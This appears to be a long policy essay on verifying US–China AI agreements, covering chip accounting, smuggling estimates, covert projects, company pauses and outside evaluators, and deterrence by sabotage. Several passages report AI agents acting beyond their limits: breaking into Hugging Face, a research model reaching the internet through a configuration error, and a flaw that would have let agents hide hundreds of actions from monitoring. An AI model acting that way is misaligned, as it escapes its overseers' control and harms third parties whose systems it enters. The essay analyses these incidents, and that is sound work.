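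American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. In September 2026 the two governments held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month President Xi Jinping visited Washington, and both sides announced a continuing dialogue and the incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", and neither quoted passage commits either side to a limit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

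The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that when the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. On 20 November President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* described the status of the dialogue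 and the incident channel as unclear.

### What a covert project would need

A covert AI project could be a form of breakout. If an agreement held every state's AI systems at about the same level, one state could secretly train a far more capable system and run thousands of copies at once to look for weaknesses in the other side's computer networks, design weapons or do further AI research. A trained system is a file, so it could stay in the building where the state trained it, and other states might learn of it only from its effects.

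Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would decide a contest between states that have nuclear weapons. But a state that gives up its own chance at a lead will want to know that its rival has done the same.

The table gives rough requirements for projects of different sizes. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip that many companies use to train AI. The power figures assume 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, including cooling. The costs assume $15,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the range in the three largest cases of alleged smuggling listed in *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

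| H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of chips and servers |
|---|---|---|
| **8** | 11 kilowatts | $120,000 to $200,000 |
| **10,000** | 14 megawatts | $150 million to $250 million |
| **100,000** | 140 megawatts | $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion |
| **660,000** | 920 megawatts | $10 billion to $17 billion |

Newer chips do more work per watt, so a project that used them would need less power. It would also need buildings and skilled people. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), Aaron Scher thinks that perhaps tens of thousands of people could help advance the most capable systems. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

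An observer can therefore look for several signs, but most of them also have lawful explanations. Large economies build data centres all the time, and a hidden one is illegal only because the state did not declare it.

### Following the chips

An observer can search for the data centre or track the chips before they reach it. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) recommends concentrating on the chips. Hidden data centres may be hard to find, and a state can now train one system across several linked sites, none of which has to be conspicuous. Chips are also closer to the activity that an agreement would limit, and only a few companies can make them. Scher's later paper gives TSMC in Taiwan, Intel, Samsung and China's SMIC as examples.

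Chip accounting begins with each state declaring the chips it has. Inspectors then count them at the data centres, and cameras record whether any leave. For new chips, the count begins at the factory. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start physical inspections immediately if they admitted each other's inspectors. Because China also makes its own chips, inspectors would have to count what leaves Chinese factories as well as check foreign suppliers' records.

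A chip's response time could also help to show where it is. A signal can't travel more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server sends a chip a message and gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 kilometres of it. Using several servers in different places could narrow this down to a general area. A secret key stored inside the chip is used to confirm its identity. Anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering first.

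A state could run forbidden work inside a declared data centre, so inspectors need to know what its chips are being used for as well as where they are. Under compute accounting, the operator logs every job, and inspectors check a sample by rerunning those jobs on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unexplained computing time is too little for a violation.

A data centre with 50,000 chips has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm how 95% of them were used, the remaining 1.8 million are enough to run 2,500 chips all month. Twenty such data centres would have enough unconfirmed chip-hours for a covert project using 50,000 chips, if its managers could make the chips work together across the sites.

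Scher and Thiergart favour a simpler method that needs no access to the operator's code. Inspectors would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. A slow connection can carry a finished system's questions and answers, but not the far larger stream of corrections that chips have to exchange when they train a new system together.

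### Chips that went missing under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of all advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers still moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's, and is about as much as the American company xAI had at the time.

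Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined the results. For one, it added up the chips reported missing outside China in indictments and the press, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of these come from two cases. US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment, and Bloomberg reported a gap in the records of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations. Epoch AI discounted the total for chips that may never have reached China and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000.

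It also made an estimate based on the market inside China, multiplying the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each and adding a share for buyers who don't use dealers. The median was 700,000.

The missing-chip calculation depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. Epoch AI puts this share between 10% and 80% in its main text, with a median of 25%, but gives a range of 10% to 60% in a note. If investigators had confirmed 150,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 80% would imply a total of about 190,000, but a rate of 10% would imply 1.5 million. Two earlier estimates gave similar totals but provide only weak confirmation. Epoch AI modelled its count of dealers largely on one of them, by the Center for a New American Security, and the other, by the newsletter ChinaTalk, started from the same work.

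Such a wide range would make it hard to set a baseline for an agreement. By Epoch AI's figures, China had legally imported or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and smuggled chips brought its total to between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If China declared 1.5 million, the United States could not tell whether the declaration was complete or left out as many as 1.3 million, nearly twice what xAI had. Egypt benefited from similar doubt in 1970, when nobody could prove which missile sites were new.

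But the export controls were much weaker than the system that Scher and Thiergart propose. Most owners did not have to show where their chips were, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China. Better records can reveal when chips are unaccounted for, as in the case of Megaspeed. The company had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, a difference of roughly 50,000. The two figures did not show where the other processors had gone, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China.

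Single inspections are less reliable. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

A covert project would not have had all 660,000 either, because the reports describe many buyers, some of whom ordered only a few hundred chips. But Epoch AI leaves out chips abroad that Chinese customers rent, which American rules generally allowed. The United States took steps to restrict such rentals in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An agreement would therefore need records of who rents chips as well as who owns them.

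### Six layers, and the sites outside them

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "layers" of verification, because any single method can fail. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement on its own once fully developed. The layers are meant to cover projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
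|---|---|---|
| **Features built into chips** | Chips keep secure records of what they have run | The other side may distrust the supplier, and older chips may need replacing |
| **Network taps** | Devices that both sides have vetted check the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| **Analog sensors** | Power meters and similar instruments show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing | Some technical problems are unsolved |
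| **Whistleblower programmes** | Staff report violations in confidence | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| **Interviews** | Inspectors question staff and compare their accounts | Some people lie well |
| **National intelligence** | States use agents, intercepted messages and computer intrusion | Third parties can't easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. A tap or sensor monitors only the chips it is connected to, so these devices can complement chip accounting but can't replace it.

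The benefit of using several layers depends on whether they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of the three layers that rely on people has a 30% chance of exposing a project. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. But a state might choose loyal staff and isolate them so well that all three layers fail. If half of all projects are protected this way, and each layer independently has a 60% chance of exposing any other project, each layer still succeeds 30% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 47%.

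Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to the six layers, which seems right. A data centre with 10,000 chips might draw 14 megawatts, about as much as a large factory, and could look like a warehouse with a lot of cooling equipment. Analysts had photographs of some of Iraq's enrichment plants but did not recognise the plants. Images are more useful for finding the largest sites, where new power lines and cooling plant are harder to explain.

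Power data can narrow the search if the observer can get it, but governments control or influence much of the data on their own grids. Suppose 2,000 industrial sites in a country use at least 14 megawatts, and one hides an AI project. Analysts combine images with power records, which lets them rule out 99% of the other sites and gives them an 80% chance of flagging the one hiding the project. Their list would include about 20 ordinary sites and, probably, the covert one. Inspectors could visit all of them within weeks if the agreement gave them the right to. Without that right, the analysts would know only that each site on the list had about a 4% chance of hiding the project.

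Power use is less helpful inside a declared data centre. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would reveal what the chips were doing if a capable state tried to disguise the work.

### Research that is too small to see

Limits on chips would not stop AI from improving, because better algorithms allow the same chips to produce a more capable system. A lasting halt would therefore have to restrict research as well, and Scher examines how to verify such a restriction. He cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them using less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

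Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements give different benefits at different scales. Researchers therefore have to test them on many more chips, and larger numbers of chips are easier to detect. How much a shortage of chips slows research is not publicly known.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying restrictions on research. Twenty apply to declared organisations and chips or aim to stop dangerous tools from spreading. The other eight are meant for covert projects, and he ranks them informally in order of priority: whistleblowers, intelligence on known suspects, intelligence to find unknown ones, interviews, international search warrants, public orders from leaders to comply, lie detection and sting operations.

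A whistleblower can reveal a project that uses too few chips for a satellite to detect. Scher bases his proposal on a programme run by the American financial regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He suggests adding asylum for the informant's family. This would make it much safer to inform on a government, although informants would still have to get themselves and their families out of the country.

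Intelligence agencies can also look for unusual hiring, chip rentals and changes in what researchers publish. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The silence was informative because so many of them had been publishing before. AI companies already keep much of their research secret, so an agency would learn less from a similar silence today.

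International search warrants would help once someone had identified a site to search. Scher would require an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, to approve them. He cites the Chemical Weapons Convention's unused challenge inspections as a precedent. Despite doubts about their reliability, he would also use lie detectors, but only to prompt further investigation. In a sting operation, officials would pose as recruiters for a covert project or try to rent chips for one.

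Scher guesses that making the forbidden research a crime might cut total effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. Criminal law would deter companies and academics much more than a government running its own secret project. But it might still lead some of the people that government tried to recruit to refuse or to report the project.

AI could weaken the detection methods that rely on people. If AI systems do most of the research, a covert project will need fewer staff, so fewer people will be able to reveal it. Scher points out that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than researchers. However, in the projects that verifiers know about, monitoring AI systems intensively would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems to refuse work that violates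 international agreements, but a government that secretly trained its own system could leave that feature out.

### The argument that a covert project would fail

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is more optimistic about detection. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group, and the plan describes how the United States and China might limit AI together. Its argument that a covert Chinese project would fail depends on five premises:

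1. The United States carries out the plan's policies competently.
2. Even if China begins diverting chips a year before the deal and does it skilfully, it can take only 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without giving Washington unambiguous evidence.
3. The parties hold back new algorithms, which a covert project could copy, while lawful computing capacity keeps growing, which it could not.
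4. With so little capacity, the covert project makes slow progress.
5. The risk of exposure accumulates every year that the project continues.

If all five hold, somebody will probably expose the project before it produces a decisive system.

The range in the second premise is an 80% interval, and the smuggling figures make it look optimistic. Epoch AI's numbers put the world's stock at about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1.4% would have been about 310,000. Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China is more than twice that, and even near the low end of its range the number is almost as large. Those chips went to many buyers over about two years, under weaker controls than the plan proposes, so the comparison doesn't refute the premise, but it does show how much depends on the first premise, that Washington would carry out the plan competently.

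A small share of the world's capacity could also be enough for a large project. The plan's median estimate for the covert project was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than twice what xAI had at the end of 2025. For a project of that size to be less than 1.4% of the total, the world would need more than 107 million, about five times as many as it had then. The plan assumes this growth will happen before the deal starts.

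A covert project with 1% of the world's computing capacity would probably fall behind in an open race, but it might soon have the most capable system in the world under an agreement that kept lawful training runs small. The plan would make such a covert breakout harder by letting lawful capacity grow, though this would also make an open breakout faster. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies rapid AI progress, objects that the extra chips would be "dry tinder", because their owners could quickly use them for the forbidden research if the agreement collapsed.

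To illustrate the fifth premise, suppose a covert project has a 20% chance of exposure each year. Its chance of staying hidden is then 80% after one year, 33% after five and about 11% after ten. The result changes if nobody knows the true rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 5%, for a well-hidden project, or 35%, for a careless one. The average is still 20%, but the chance of staying hidden for ten years rises to 31%, and nearly all the projects that do so have the 5% rate. The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted about 17 years under a treaty that banned it, though that treaty had no inspectors.

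Members of the AI Futures Project disagreed about covert projects while they were writing the plan, and they remain very uncertain about this part.

### Faster algorithms, scattered sites and missing chips

A covert project that improves its algorithms needs less time to finish, so there are fewer years in which it could be exposed. Suppose a project would need 20 years to build a decisive system with the algorithms it has at the start, and the chance of exposure is 20% a year. The table shows what happens if steady improvement in algorithms lets the same chips do more each year.

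| Improvement in algorithms | Time to finish | Chance of finishing unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 20 years | 1% |
| **Efficiency doubles every two years** | About 6 years | 26% |
| **Efficiency doubles every year** | About 4 years | 42% |

This is why *Plan A* restricts algorithms and why Scher wants to verify limits on research. Limits on chips and on research both have to work. Even if verifiers could track every chip, a covert project could still finish within a few years if research continued in small clusters. It would need less time if the deal came after AI systems had begun to speed up AI research, because it would start with better tools.

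Spreading training over many sites makes a covert project harder to find by searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart think a large training run could be split among groups of about 5,000 chips, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. A project with 100,000 chips could occupy 20 sites, each using about 7 megawatts.

Each additional site also needs staff, power and network connections, which give observers more chances to notice something. If each of the 20 sites had a 2% chance of exposure a year, independently of the others, the project would have a 33% chance of exposure a year. Spreading out would then be riskier than using a single site with a 20% chance. It would reduce the risk only if each small site's chance were below about 1.1%. Scher suggests that an agreement might also ban research into training across many sites, because it would undermine the verification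 system.

The hardest objection to *Plan A* is that the evidence may stay ambiguous. *Plan A* estimates what China could divert without giving unambiguous proof, so the United States could have suspicions that it can't confirm. Chip records will also contain honest mistakes. If they were wrong about 0.5% of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 110,000 would be missing on paper even if no one had cheated. That is enough for a large project, so the United States couldn't tell from a gap of this size whether one existed.

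Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. An inspector who finds 5,000 chips missing would not have to prove how they were being used, and the state would have to account for them or break the agreement openly. European rules on military exercises used a similar approach, but Russia ignored them in 2022. A state may also refuse for reasons other than hiding a violation, as Saddam Hussein did when inspectors wanted to enter his palaces. Under the rule, governments would respond sooner, but they would still have to decide how severely.

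### Monitoring and the scope for agreement

Scher and Thiergart hope that effective verification would help bring about agreements, and Baker and colleagues think states may refuse to limit AI without it. Mark Daley, whose work on verification drew on the nuclear test-ban talks, argues that better monitoring can also narrow agreement.

More precise monitoring could create at least two problems. A device that can confirm what a data centre is training may also reveal how its owner builds AI systems, which would make it harder to balance transparency against security. Better instruments may also lead governments that would once have accepted a rough count of large data centres to insist on a complete record of every chip, which their rivals are less likely to allow.

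Some of the devices that Baker and colleagues describe, however, would analyse data confidentially and report only whether it matched the declaration. If engineers can build such devices and both sides trust them, monitoring could improve without revealing much more. Neither condition holds yet, so Daley's argument is more relevant to an agreement in the next few years than to one much later.

Daley argues for a pact limited to mutual warning. Such a pact would be much easier to agree because neither side would have to open its data centres or give up any research. Both governments would also have an interest in some of the warnings, such as one about an AI system that had escaped its developers' control and was spreading through both countries' networks.

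A warning pact would do little against a surprise move, because a state with a covert project would not report it. The pact would be useful for preventing accidents and misunderstandings, and for letting each side ask about suspicious activity before acting on it. In a crisis like the one around Able Archer in 1983, being able to ask might help more than having another sensor.

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 is the closest existing arrangement. Public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Free Press Journal reports that Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which ones they must report. Until they do,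 either side could keep quiet about an accident in a secret project without breaking any promise.

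## AI developers' commitments and deterrence without a treaty

Without a treaty that provides for inspections, a company can still promise to slow down or to let outsiders examine its work, and a state can threaten to sabotage any AI project that would give its rival a decisive lead. Both restraints depend on somebody noticing an advance before it takes effect. American developers made several such promises in 2026, and their record gives some idea of how much outsiders can check. The threat of sabotage is still only a proposal.

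### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI has promised to slow or stop work on any system it cannot safeguard well enough, but it decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. It acted on the promise in August 2026, a month after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The pause covered OpenAI's latest models intended for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer.

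OpenAI's smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products all continued, Fortune (2026) reported. The new security measures still caused significant costs and delays, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A pause is better evidence of good faith if it sets the company back, but outsiders know about these costs and delays mainly from OpenAI. The company also had its own reason to stop, because its agents had got out of control. The pause therefore doesn't show that OpenAI would stop merely to reassure a competitor.

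In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October but that OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. A competitor that paused in response and waited for the announcement to resume would have lost three more weeks of training than OpenAI.

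Outside reviewers had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, urged AI companies to slow down and committed his own company to admitting outside evaluators. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

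A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) gives the terms. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged matters and the architecture of its models. METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

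Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike those banks, Anthropic volunteered and could presumably end the arrangement.

The new terms are much better than those of the earlier agreement. Under that agreement, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from a single internal report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing.

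On 5 November METR published a more revealing study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), under a separate arrangement that had begun before the embedding. Researchers spent about 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI itself probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic was entitled to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so the public could not check the reasoning behind the conclusion.

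The study made it possible to check one of Anthropic's statements. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was accurate but more reassuring than the private one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

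### The White House accord and OpenAI's evaluators

On 29 September six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging among other things to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the companies as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. A company can easily keep the pledge to work with evaluators if it can choose them and decide what they see.

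OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November and said the agreements fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this claim plausible but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise to match Anthropic.

The published terms support him. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which employees they may speak to. One evaluator, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months, but OpenAI may withhold information for security reasons or to protect intellectual property. OpenAI also conceded that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine's account agrees with NPR's *OpenAI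 announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One researcher told NPR that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they may ask to interview people not on the approved list.

Who chooses the interviewees matters a great deal if a company has something to hide. Suppose 30 of a company's 1,000 employees know about a secret model, and evaluators interview 50 people. If the evaluators pick the 50 at random, they have a 79% chance of meeting at least one who knows, but the chance could be zero if the company picks them. Even random selection only helps if an employee who knows is willing to talk.

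### What outsiders can observe

An outsider without this kind of access has to rely on indirect signs. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, usually when it releases the model.

| Source | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing purchases** | How much capacity a company has | What the chips are doing; better algorithms |
| **Hiring and publications** | New priorities, or a sudden silence | Research that AI does in place of staff |
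| **System cards** | Test results for a released model | Models the company has not released |
| **Outside evaluators** | Unreleased models and internal data | Whatever the company withholds or redacts |
| **Whistleblowers** | The existence and purpose of secret work | Projects known only to a few loyal people |
| **Accidents** | What a model did outside its test environment | Models that stay contained |

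Computing purchases are the easiest of these to follow, and governments could track chips more closely under an agreement, but Anthropic's case shows that such tracking can miss a lot. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration, so an observer who watched only that growth would have had no reason to suspect it.

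Accidents have revealed a surprising amount to outsiders. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and the intrusion at Hugging Face led to the first outside investigation of how those agents had behaved. The 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk similarly gave outsiders some evidence of a secret programme. But careful developers will have fewer accidents, so this source is least useful for detecting preparations by the rivals who plan best.

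### Why internal use is the hard case

A developer can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends. If the model helps build a better one, the company gains an advantage before any customer has used either. Without a release, there may be no system card, and nobody outside the company can test the model. None of the pledges described above forbids this internal use. From outside, the work looks like ordinary research on the same chips in the same buildings.

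In 2026, Anthropic sped up its AI development with models it had not released, apparently without meaning to deceive anyone. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three such models, whose training ended in July, August–September and September–October. METR's report appeared in November, three to four months after the first was ready. At twice the earlier pace, a developer would make as much progress in that time as it previously made in six to eight months.

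Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could have missed the acceleration, seeing a single jump and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15–30% in 2026. If a well-informed outsider underestimated the speedup by so much, a rival government might too.

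Some of the internal evidence is also weak. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the gain they had reported with an earlier model. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of a similar survey, partly because earlier research had shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers.

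Holding a model back from release is also ambiguous. A company might do it because the model is dangerous, or because it is racing for a decisive lead and wants to keep the model for itself. The delay is almost no evidence for either motive (its likelihood ratio is close to 1) unless outsiders can learn how the company is using the model in the meantime. A pledge that covered only releases could even help a racing company, which would get credit for caution while it kept using the model.

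### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the causes of the acceleration were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Anthropic also worries that malicious people could use some safety information.

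Companies have good reason to worry that disclosure would give competitors a roadmap. A paragraph about a better training method may be all a competitor needs, whereas a nuclear inspector who learns where a missile base is doesn't learn how to build a missile. States face the same difficulty when inspections would reassure one side but endanger the other. But a company hiding a breakout would give the same reasons for its redactions, so they are weak evidence of its intentions either way.

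An independent evaluator can reduce the problem by examining the evidence and publishing only its judgement. METR is well placed to do this because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies, although they give it free use of their models. But it told readers that they had to rely on its judgement more than it considered ideal, and Anthropic had refused a few of its requests for data. A competitor deciding whether to slow down, or a foreign government deciding whether it is in danger, may want more evidence than the judgement of six people in California.

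### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A foreign government has no such evaluator and may prefer to rely on threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect a state that sees a rival making a bid for superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, to disable the project before it succeeds. The state could begin with cyberattacks and go as far as missile strikes on data centres, and if every state expects this response, none will make such a bid.

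Their argument depends on these premises:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and the state that controlled it first would dominate the others. If that state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger.
2. Rival states understand this and will not accept a large disadvantage.
3. They can tell when a project is approaching superintelligence, early enough to act.
4. They can disable the project, and do so again if it restarts.
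5. They are willing to, and the state behind the project knows it.

The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War, but MAIM depends much more on timely detection. A nuclear state can retaliate after an attack as long as some of its weapons survive. Under MAIM, the threatened state has to act before its rival succeeds, because afterwards it may be too weak to respond.

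### Striking too late, or at the wrong target

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold accepts most of the proposal, but in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) he gives four reasons to doubt that states could observe each other well enough.

Chips and data centres are poor measures of AI progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than comparable American models. Senior officials from two American administrations said that R1 had surprised them. METR's later finding about training compute also supports this point about algorithms.

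Progress may also come in bursts. Suppose a project takes 12 months at the ordinary pace, and a rival needs four months to find and confirm it and two more to sabotage it. The rival finishes with six months to spare. If AI doubles the pace of research, the project takes six months and the rival has no margin. At four times the pace, the project finishes in three months, before the rival has confirmed that it exists.

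The work is also spread among many organisations. At least a dozen American laboratories develop advanced models, some at several sites. The spying that MAIM relies on can itself cause a crisis, since a spy who reports on a rival's progress can also steal its methods. A state that fears sabotage also has a strong reason to spread false information about its own progress.

These problems could lead to false alarms or missed warnings. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, mistaking this for a bid for superintelligence, and attacking. He also imagines American agencies missing a new model design until it is too late. A false alarm would mean an attack on a nuclear power. If each side also thinks the other is about to strike, each has a reason to strike first.

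Destroying the right building might not be enough, because the owner can keep copies of a trained model elsewhere.

### The replies

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated part of this objection. They want states to develop ways to tell dangerous projects from acceptable ones, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves consumers. Arnold doubts that Washington or Beijing would make this distinction both accurately and quickly.

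They also think it relatively easy to spy on and sabotage a rival's AI project. This is their best reply, but it may apply more to one side than the other. Arnold describes security at Western laboratories as shockingly lax, while Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate, even though China's leading companies increasingly publish their models. If so, China could watch American projects better than the United States could watch Chinese ones. The threat of sabotage would then restrain American developers more, and the US government, with less information, might be quicker to assume the worst.

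MAIM's proponents respond to the point about scattered development by saying that AI-assisted verification can help in the far future, when projects need less computing power in one place. Arnold objects that these tools don't exist yet and may arrive too late. The proponents also recommend communication and verification between the rivals, and remote sites for data centres so that an attack would spare civilians. These measures would help, but MAIM becomes less of an alternative to a treaty as it relies more on agreed verification.

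A defender could also say that deterrence needs only a good chance of detection, but the chance required depends on how much a state would gain from success. Suppose a state would lose 20 if a rival sabotaged its project. If success is worth 10, a one-in-three chance of sabotage removes the incentive to try. If success is worth 100, the chance has to be above 83%. If superintelligence would be decisive, rivals have a reason to strike, but the state building it also has more to gain, which makes the project much harder to deter.

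Arnold thinks MAIM could work if states tracked algorithms, talent and energy as well as chips, and agreed on clear thresholds for action. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also argues that deterrence requires clear red lines that states can monitor. States could fairly easily monitor a limit on the size of training runs, but it would not restrain better algorithms. A limit on how much AI speeds up research would be closer to the danger, but that speedup would be very hard to measure. After studying one willing company for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company's models' benchmark scores were rising, from all causes, at 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier rate. Publicly, it could say only that AI probably caused most of the increase.

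### Which premises have evidence behind them

There is now some evidence that AI speeds up AI research, which is part of the case for expecting superintelligence. The evidence comes from one company and concerns well-specified tasks. METR also said that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. It is conjecture that this speedup will lead to superintelligence, or that superintelligence would let one state dominate the rest.

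Governments follow each other's AI programmes, but they may not detect a decisive advance in time. The limited evidence suggests they would not. DeepSeek surprised Washington, and the acceleration at Anthropic surprised people who study AI professionally. However, neither case is a fair test of an intelligence service looking for a particular project, and nobody outside government knows what such a service can detect.

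Stuxnet and the air strikes on Iran's enrichment plants show that sabotage can set back a technical project if the attackers know where it is. No one knows whether attackers could do this repeatedly against software that can be moved.

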